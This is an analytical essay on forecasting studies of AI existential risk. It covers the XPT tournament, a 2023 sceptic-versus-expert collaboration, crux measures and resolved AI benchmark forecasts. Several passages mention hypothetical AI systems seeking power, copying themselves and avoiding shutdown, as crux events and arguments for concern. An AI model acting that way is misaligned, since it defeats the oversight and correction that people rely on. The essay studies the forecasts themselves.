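The Forecasting Research Institute has arranged two long arguments between superforecasters and concerned experts, the XPT in 2022 and a smaller study in the spring of 2023, and neither closed much of the gap between their estimates. Arguing at length should bring the estimates closer if superforecasters give low ones because they have never properly heard the case for concern, or if concerned experts give high ones because they rarely meet a good sceptic.

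### Four months of arguing for prizes

The XPT was supposed to produce agreement. According to Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was for experts to bring knowledge, superforecasters to bring skill at prediction, and teams competing for money to converge on good answers. Over four stages, participants first forecast alone and later refined their forecasts and written reasons in teams. According to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the design gave people an incentive to be accurate and to write reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

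On the long-range questions, the prize money depended on how well participants predicted one another's answers, a method called reciprocal scoring. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) found that forecasters randomly assigned to this method were as accurate as forecasters scored on real outcomes, and that both groups were more accurate than a control group. But the method rewards a superforecaster for correctly predicting that the experts will say 3%, even if she disagrees with them.

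After four months, neither side had materially changed the other's views, but this doesn't by itself show that anyone reasoned badly. Suppose a superforecaster at 0.38% and an expert at 3% hear a new argument and agree that it should double the odds of extinction. They end up at about 0.76% and 5.8%, still nearly eightfold apart. To reach the same figure, they would need to agree on the odds before hearing the argument, or treat each other's disagreement as evidence. If each considered the other an equally good judge, both would move from their original estimates to about 1.1%. So the tournament shows that participants gave the other side's opinion little weight. Careless deference would produce the opposite result, but this one fits the narrower charge that people defer only to their own side.

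In their journal paper on the tournament, Karger and colleagues offer a different explanation. They say the failure to converge would be puzzling among ideal reasoners, but is less so if people with limited time look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when a wrong forecast won't embarrass them soon. Strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts and made particularly extreme long-range forecasts themselves, but their short-range forecasts were not particularly extreme.

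These findings are consistent with the explanation but don't establish it. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it surpasses people would also give ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for 2100. Both forecasts could come from sound reasoning. The explanation should apply equally to the superforecasters.

### A smaller argument between chosen opponents

Some readers of the XPT's results thought that the participants hadn't engaged with one another enough, or that the tournament had lacked experts who could make the case for AI risk well. The institute designed its 2023 adversarial collaboration partly to test these complaints. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe how 22 people spent eight weeks on one central question, whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant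 either extinction or a collapse that kept world output below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the risk of AI extinction below 1% in the XPT and had impressed the organisers or other participants with their reasoning. The organisers found the 11 concerned experts through EA contacts and expected them to give more than 10%. Several of these experts also had strong public records on short-range forecasts. Because the organisers picked people who disagreed, the useful result is how much the gap between the groups changed. The size of that gap is no guide to the gap between superforecasters and experts in general.

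The sceptics prepared by reading essays by Holden Karnofsky and other material that Open Philanthropy's staff recommended. Most of them also attended three one-hour question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and ARIA, a British government research agency. The two groups then argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with somebody from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for evidence that might change their minds. Moderators stepped in a few times when exchanges became combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned expert spent 31, so the study was a more thorough test of the sceptics' willingness to change their minds than of the concerned experts'.

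| Group | Time | Median | Mean | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | Start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% | 3% |
| Sceptics | End | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% | 2% |
| Concerned experts | Start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% | 65% |
| Concerned experts | End | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% | 55% |

The concerned group's median estimate was 250 times the sceptical group's at the start and about 167 times at the end. The most worried sceptic and the least worried concerned expert ended with nearly the same estimates, 2% and 2.4%.

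Six concerned experts lowered their estimates and none raised them, but much of this movement had little to do with the debate. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4 was released that March. One of these three cut an estimate from 60% to 30%, partly for that reason. Of the other three, one had come to understand better how often other species died out after humans arrived, one had shifted some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover, and one gave no reason.

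Five of the sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them and one only corrected a typing error. Their median rose slightly while their mean fell, so they didn't move as a group in either direction.

This is fairly good evidence that the sceptics' low figures didn't come from ignorance of the arguments. They had spent about 80 hours on the subject, and people who take the risk seriously had chosen their reading. Fear of looking foolish is also a weak explanation for why their estimates stayed low. A sceptic could have made a large concession by moving from 0.1% to 2%, and hardly anyone would have called the new figure alarmist. But eight weeks is short compared with the years that many concerned experts have spent on the question, and people who read a case in order to debate it may mostly look for its faults.

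### Could each side state the other's case?

At the end of the project, the organisers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. Both groups gave much the same list for the sceptics: many separate things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, killing everyone is very hard, the case for concern rests on theory without much evidence, and people have a good chance of controlling dangerous AI. For the concerned side, both groups mentioned rapid progress, the difficulty of making AI safe, the tendency of very different AIs to seek power or resources, commercial pressure to be careless, and the weakness of historical rates as a guide to something new.

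The match wasn't perfect. The sceptics also thought 2100 was too soon for AI dangerous enough to cause extinction, but this wasn't among the main themes in their opponents' summary. The sceptics were much more likely than their opponents to count general precaution among the best arguments for concern. This may have been the part of the case they found easiest to accept, because someone can think a small risk of disaster deserves attention without thinking the risk is large.

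Rosenberg and colleagues conclude from the similarity of the lists that misunderstanding was unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement, though they accept that a deeper kind of understanding might take longer. A stricter test would be to see whether judges from each side could tell which unsigned summaries their opponents had written.

Participants who understood the other side's arguments didn't always respect the other side. One sceptic, whom the study calls Blake, complained that the concerned team spent "too much time in silos that lack ideological diversity". Blake also imitated the concerned team's irritation when listing the best arguments for concern, accusing the sceptics of "smug dismissiveness" about why AIs with very different goals might all seek power. Some participants thought the other group had misunderstood them or got its facts wrong. Still, seven of the 11 sceptics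 were satisfied with the concerned group and one was dissatisfied, while six of the 11 concerned experts were satisfied with the sceptics and three were dissatisfied. In the final survey, one concerned expert, Quentin, said the sceptics' most helpful point was the delay in fitting AI into the economy.

So people could know an argument and repeat it accurately, yet give it very different weight. The sceptics tended to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted to see AI do something dangerous. The concerned experts were more willing to follow such arguments to their conclusion. In its summary of the study, the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that personality might contribute to this difference. The sceptics spent longer on each question, met more deadlines and answered emails more readily, which may mean they were more conscientious. But the organisers had recruited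 them from people who did well in a four-month tournament, so their diligence may have more to do with how they were recruited than with why they doubt the risk. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned experts were more open to new experience.

### Closer agreement over a thousand years

A participant suggested asking about a wider range of outcomes over a longer period, and the answers showed that much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned experts.

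Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad, compared with 40% for the concerned experts. These were the medians for each period:

| Period | Sceptics | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Never in this time | 70% | 60% |

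The sceptics' column adds up to about 110% because the medians can come from different people. The sceptics spread the danger over centuries, while the concerned experts put nearly all of it in this century. The median concerned expert said AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045. The median sceptic said 2450, although three sceptics said it would never happen.

This weakens the charge that the sceptics refuse to imagine dramatic change. Many of them also considered their own estimates worryingly high, and one, called Gus in the study, described 1% as "a high risk". They may still be wrong about how fast change will come, and a shared habit of expecting slow change would produce that error.

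The definition of catastrophe also explains some of the gap. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median estimate was 1% among the sceptics and 32% among the concerned. The gap narrowed to a factor of 32 because the sceptics thought it much easier for AI to kill most people than to kill everyone or prevent recovery for a million years.

The groups were also less uniform than their medians suggest. When participants considered what they would conclude if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070, five concerned experts said that this would raise their estimate of the risk, since it would show how powerful AI had become. The other six said that it would lower their estimate, since people would evidently have kept such powerful AI under control. If these experts were repeating a common line, they would probably have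 agreed about something so central to it.

### How to measure what would change a mind

The collaboration's main task was to find cruxes, which are events that would change people's estimates by happening or not happening. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and the organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all answerable by 2030.

An event is a poor crux if it would change someone's mind completely but will almost certainly never happen. The researchers therefore used a measure called value of information, which combines how likely an event is with how much it would change a person's estimate. It works by comparing her uncertainty now with the uncertainty she expects to have once she knows whether the event happened. For a probability p, the uncertainty (or entropy) is

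H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

This is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. If U is the catastrophe and C is the possible crux, the value of information is

H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U if C)) + (1 − P(C)) × H(P(U if not C))].

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If that happens, she will raise her estimate to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. Her uncertainty, calculated with base-10 logarithms, is now 0.2173, and she expects it to fall to 0.2128 once she knows the result. The difference, 0.0045, is the value of information. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all 0.2173, so this crux has about 2% of the maximum value, which was a high score for a question in the study.

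Comparing the groups requires the percentage of the maximum, because a person who is nearly certain has little uncertainty to lose. The maximum is about 0.0034 for someone at 0.1% and 0.24 for someone at 25%, roughly 70 times as much. Someone at 0.1% also can't expect to change her mind very often without contradicting herself. If she saw more than a 10% chance of ending up at 1% or higher, her estimate today would already have to be above 0.1%.

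### Each side would follow its own people

Among the questions due to resolve by 2030, the one with the highest median value for each group was whether people on its own side would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster from the XPT would put AI extinction at 5% or more. For the concerned experts, it was whether at least three of five alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would say that they had halved their estimates of existential catastrophe. These are the groups' median answers:

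| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance it happens | Risk if it does | Risk if it doesn't | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters reach 5% | Sceptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% | 1.15% |
| Superforecasters reach 5% | Concerned experts | 30% | 28% | 17% | 0.43% |
| Alignment researchers halve their estimates | Sceptics | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0% |
| Alignment researchers halve their estimates | Concerned experts | 20% | 6% | 32% | 2.43% |

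Every concerned expert who answered would become less worried if the alignment researchers did. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change their estimates. Gus said that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me", and that any reaction would depend on why they had changed their minds. The concerned experts would give the superforecasters some attention, but less than they would give the alignment researchers.

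The wording partly explains why the sceptics look more closed-minded here. An alignment researcher who went from 20% to 10% would still have an estimate 100 times the median sceptic's 0.1%, so the sceptic would have little reason to go lower. A rise among superforecasters from 0.38% to 5% would be a much bigger change proportionally, and would bring them closer to the concerned experts. It would be fairer to ask the sceptics how they would respond if the five researchers came down to 1%.

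The two groups also disagreed about how often people change their minds. The concerned experts gave a 30% chance that the superforecasters' estimate of the risk would reach 5%, while the sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters, gave this a 5% chance. This resembles the XPT finding that strong proponents of AI risk overestimate how worried others are. But the concerned experts also expected more alarming events before 2030, which would give superforecasters a reason to raise their estimate. They also gave a higher chance than the sceptics did that the alignment researchers would become less worried.

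All these answers are rough. The organisers recommended about ten minutes for each of the two questions about peers and collected no detailed reasons. With at most 11 people in a group, one or two different answers could move a median noticeably. The medians in each row also may not describe any real person. An individual's present estimate must equal the weighted average of the risk if an event happens and the risk if it doesn't, using the chance of each as its weight. The concerned experts' medians for the alignment researchers give a weighted average of 27%, although their median estimate began at 25% and ended at 20%. The sceptics' medians for the superforecasters give 0.07% instead of 0.1%.

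Riley, one of the concerned experts, did give consistent answers. Riley began at 30% and thought there was a 20% chance that the researchers would halve their estimates. Riley would have gone down to 15% if they did and up to about 34% if they didn't.

### Conformity or trust in what peers learn

A critic could take this as evidence that members of both communities wait to hear what their friends think. Psychologists distinguish normative influence, where people go along with others to fit in, from informational influence, where people assume that others know something. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks informational influence is more likely here. If people whose reasoning a participant trusts have changed their minds by 2030, she can infer that something surprising persuaded them. The institute leaves it to future research to separate the two.

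The other answers support the institute's reading. The median sceptic would raise their risk estimate to 1% if METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group found that leading AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the wild. They would make the same change if the superforecasters' estimate reached 5%. But they saw a 5% chance of the superforecasters moving that far and only a 1% chance of METR or a similar group making that finding, which makes the superforecasters' opinion the more valuable crux.

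The same is true of the concerned experts. Their median estimate would fall to 2% if most people who had thought carefully about the alignment problem agreed that someone had found a solution that should work in principle. The alignment researchers' change of mind would lower it less, but the concerned experts thought that change four times as likely as agreement on a solution. This comparison is less clear-cut than the one for the sceptics, because experts chosen by the concerned team would decide whether the solution counted.

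A question about peers has a built-in advantage in this kind of contest. Superforecasters might become more worried because of a dangerous test result, an accident, a new argument or something nobody has thought of yet. At least one of these is more likely to happen than any particular one, so the question about peers can score higher than a question about a single cause, even among people who don't care what their peers think.

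The organisers also believe that most participants, when answering, considered everything an event would imply about the world in 2030. A sceptic who imagined superforecasters saying 5% would therefore also have imagined whatever had alarmed those superforecasters.

Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, so the question was partly about themselves. They made up about a tenth of the group whose median they were forecasting, and they resembled the rest in training and outlook. If that median rose from 0.38% to 5%, about a 13-fold increase, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold (though the superforecasters' figure is for extinction and the sceptics' is for the broader existential catastrophe). Similar proportional increases are what these nine would expect if everyone in the group reacted to the same news in the same way without copying each other, whereas a sceptic who wanted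 only to fit in would raise their estimate to 5%.

None of this rules out conformity. People seldom notice when they are going along with their friends, and they would be unlikely to report it in a ten-minute forecast. Trusting peers' evidence is also deference, and it becomes a problem if each side thinks only its own members are worth learning from. If a concerned expert would lower their estimate because Christiano lowered his, and a sceptic would ignore him, at least one of them is misjudging how much he knows.

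Researchers could separate the explanations by asking sceptics about two versions of the same future. In both, METR would report that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid shutdown, but other superforecasters would have become worried in only one. If sceptics gave much the same answer both times, they would be responding to the evidence. If they changed their estimates only when their colleagues had become worried, they would be deferring, though possibly for the good reason that colleagues might spot a flaw in the report.

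### What would bring the groups closer

The answer to a question can be informative for one group and still leave the two groups further apart. To find questions that would bring them together, the researchers paired every sceptic with every concerned expert, making 121 pairs, and calculated how much each pair could expect to disagree once they knew the answer.

The answer to the question about the alignment researchers would widen the gap more than the answer to any other question due by 2030. The middle pair for this question was Riley and Claire, a sceptic who put the risk at 0.0000001% and wouldn't change her estimate whatever the researchers said. Both thought the researchers probably wouldn't halve their estimates. If the researchers didn't, Riley would become a little more worried and Claire would stay where she was, so their expected gap rose from 30 percentage points to about 33.

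METR's test was the best question for narrowing the gap, ranking first for 49 of the 121 pairs, while the next best ranked first for seven. But it would reduce the expected disagreement in the median pair by only about 5%, or roughly one percentage point out of 23. Most of the reduction would come from the more likely outcome, in which nobody finds that AI has these abilities by the end of 2030. The median concerned expert's estimate would then drop from 25% to about 23%, while the sceptics' would stay near 0.1%. If METR did find them, the sceptics' estimate would rise tenfold, but only to 1%.

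## What do resolved forecasts say about either group's shared outlook?

Some of the questions that the two groups answered in 2022 have since resolved, so their forecasts can be checked for a shared bias. If people who work on AI talk one another into expecting too much of it, their forecasts of AI progress should be mostly too high, while superforecasters' forecasts should be mostly too low if they share a habit of expecting too little change. A group with no shared bias should forecast too high about as often as too low, and ten forecasts in a row that were too low would happen by chance only about once in 1,000 tries.

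That figure assumes the ten questions are unrelated. We also can't tell what caused a lean from the lean alone, because people who have never met will all guess too low if none of them knows about something important.

### What the groups expected of AI

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 XPT questions that had resolved, which covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. AI had done much better than most participants expected on three tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). In July 2025 AI systems also reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. These are the probabilities each group had given to what happened:

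| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Superforecasters averaged 9.7% and experts 24.6%. Like the superforecasters, the experts expected too little AI progress, which counts against the claim that experts exaggerated its speed. Not all of these experts were concerned experts, but the tournament's strongest proponents of AI risk didn't make particularly extreme short-range forecasts either. The superforecasters underestimated progress by more, as they would if they shared a tendency to expect slow change.

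They could have made this mistake without influencing one another, though. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) describes an earlier set of forecasts for the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, commissioned through the forecasting company Hypermind. AI's results were at the far upper end of what those forecasters had thought possible. The article's author and the AI experts he talked to had also expected too little.

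### Four surprises or one?

The table seems to show that superforecasters were wrong four times. If the four results were unrelated, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 by the experts', which is 65 times as likely. Someone who started with no opinion about which group understood AI progress better would then be about 98% sure that it was the experts.

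But the four results were closely related. Anyone who foresaw in 2022 that language models would improve quickly would probably have given all four a high probability. The chance of all four can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, the Olympiad gold, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. If the gold had made the other three certain, the ratio would be only 3.7, and the person with no opinion would end up 79% sure. The right figure is between these extremes, probably nearer the lower one.

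The benchmark failures are not independent evidence, any more than the opinions of three friends who have read the same report. The earlier Hypermind forecasts also add little, because they covered two of the same tests over part of the same period.

Forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes underestimated progress on AI benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, according to an analysis on Open Philanthropy's website. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the estimated amount of computing that a dollar could buy was soon outside the XPT's 90% range. Ajeya Cotra's forecast was also wrong, but by less.

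Later benchmark forecasts, made by people who had watched two years of fast progress, were much closer than those made in 2022. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey about progress during 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best AI scored 40.7%. The two clear misses were still underestimates. The forecast for simple computer tasks was 60% and the result was 72.6%, while forecasts for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, were 20 percentage points too low.

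### Where expecting less change was right

The XPT's climate questions had the opposite result. Both groups expected green technology to improve faster than it did, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

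In both fields superforecasters expected less change than the specialists did, which made their forecasts less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate technology. The specialists' record is ambiguous in the same way. People may choose a field because they expect great things from it, and may go on expecting them whatever happens. That habit would have made AI researchers look wise after 2022 and climate researchers look naive. With only one field favoring each group, nobody can tell whether the AI experts understood something about AI or just had the usual enthusiasm for their own subject.

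Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that chance could easily produce. Superforecasters and experts were both far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public.

Individual participants did no better than a formula that predicted no change, or one that continued the existing trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. This counts somewhat against the view that superforecasters expect too little change, since predicting no change would have been at least as accurate as their forecasts. If they do underestimate change, they do so on AI questions rather than in general.

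Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, so many of their errors must have cancelled out. This is some evidence that they didn't all make the same mistake on every question. It is weaker evidence about AI, because most of them could still share an error there, which a median can't remove.

### Did accurate forecasters worry more?

The institute also divided participants into four groups by how accurate their short-range forecasts were. The most accurate quarter were not reliably more or less worried about long-run risks than the least accurate.

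The concerned experts did not score worse than the people who gave low estimates. This counts against the idea that concerned experts get carried away, and against the idea that low estimates come from a generally better grasp of the world. But the scores combine different subjects, so a participant who did well on hydrogen and nuclear weapons could count as accurate after badly misjudging AI. A better test would compare the extinction estimates of people who gave the four AI results a high probability with those of people who gave them a low one. Even then, a strong link might only show that people who expect fast progress also expect more danger.

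### What forecasters expected by 2026

The institute has since set up a larger panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), and every month it surveys the panel's computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and members of the public. The panel's experts come from a wider range of fields than the XPT's AI experts did, and many may not be especially worried about extinction. The panel is therefore a better guide to how superforecasters compare with experts in general than to how they compare with concerned experts.

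Experts on the panel have also underestimated AI. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* treats this as a sign of substantial underestimation, but cautions in a footnote that the test had only 15 problems. Earlier models had each solved one (7%) and had solved three between them, while GPT-5.2 solved five (33%). It therefore solved only two more than all the earlier models combined, which is a smaller advance than the jump from 7% to 33% suggests.

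That survey found that when superforecasters and experts disagreed about progress, the experts usually expected more. In several forecasts from the first half of 2026, the superforecasters expected more. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the median forecasts for software tasks and for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all their mental work at a reasonable cost. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the medians for ForecastBench, which compares the accuracy of AI and human forecasters.

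| Milestone | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |
| AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | not given |

(The task lengths are the time a human expert would need.)

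On 8 May 2026, three days before the close of the survey with the software questions, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was close to what both groups expected for the end of the year, more than seven months later. A few panellists may have seen the result before they answered.

The superforecasters also changed their minds more than the experts did. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap. People whose identity was tied to a belief in slow change would be unlikely to raise their ratings. But participants didn't all shift together, since 74% moved by no more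 than a point and 11% lowered their rating by more than a point.

The AGI forecast will be a poor test of either group's outlook. It counts as correct when more than half the panel agrees that AGI exists, so the people whose shared assumptions are being tested will also judge whether they were right.

### When the machines caught up

Superforecasters have their own reputation at stake when they predict when AI will beat them on ForecastBench. Their median prediction was 2028, earlier than experts or the public predicted. This seems to be evidence that the group isn't protecting its reputation. But many of them also said an AI win wouldn't mean much, because the human scores date from 2024, many questions reward access to data more than judgment, and so many systems take part that one could win by luck. A superforecaster who believes this can predict an early defeat without conceding much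 about their own skill.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. One, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them for the first time on questions taken from prediction markets, which depend more on judgment. Good Judgment, the company that sells the superforecasters' forecasts, objected in *Not So Fast* that improving AI systems were being compared with a human record that had not been updated for two years. The institute acknowledges this weakness and planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn.

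A competition with new human forecasts found much the same thing. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to rule out chance. Their lead had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The four best individual forecasters were people. The panel's question remains open because these professionals aren't the Good Judgment superforecasters and the AI team didn't beat them. But AI came close to the milestone well before either group's median date.

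### What faster progress implies for extinction

The panel's forecasts show how much a mistake about the speed of AI progress could affect estimates of catastrophic risk. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimated the chance that an AI catastrophe would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 2% if progress up to 2030 was slow and 10% if it was rapid. If these were the only two possibilities, someone who accepted both figures and thought rapid progress 10% likely would put the overall risk at 2.8%. If the news convinced her that rapid progress was 90% likely, her estimate would more than triple, to 9.2%.

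AI experts in the XPT put the chance of a catastrophe on this scale at 12%, higher than the panel's experts later put it even assuming rapid progress. Three years of surprisingly fast progress should, if anything, have raised the later estimate. The most likely reason for the difference is that the XPT attracted experts who were more worried, which fits the concern about how its organisers recruited them.

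The XPT superforecasters' extinction estimate rose only to 1% when they assumed AGI by 2070, so correcting their view of how fast AI will advance would leave much of the disagreement in place. The remaining disagreement is about what powerful AI would do and whether people could control it, and none of the resolved questions tests that. Even if concerned experts were right about benchmarks and superforecasters were wrong, the experts could still have talked one another into an exaggerated view of the danger, and the superforecasters could be right that humanity would survive.

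Superforecasters do take some kinds of harm from AI seriously. The median superforecaster on the panel gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, compared with 62% for the median expert.

More XPT questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the experts will have given the correct outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did, but if he hasn't, the superforecasters will have given it only 1.09 times the probability that the experts did. Since Bostrom's book drew many people into AI safety, some of the experts may simply have had a better idea of what he was likely to say.
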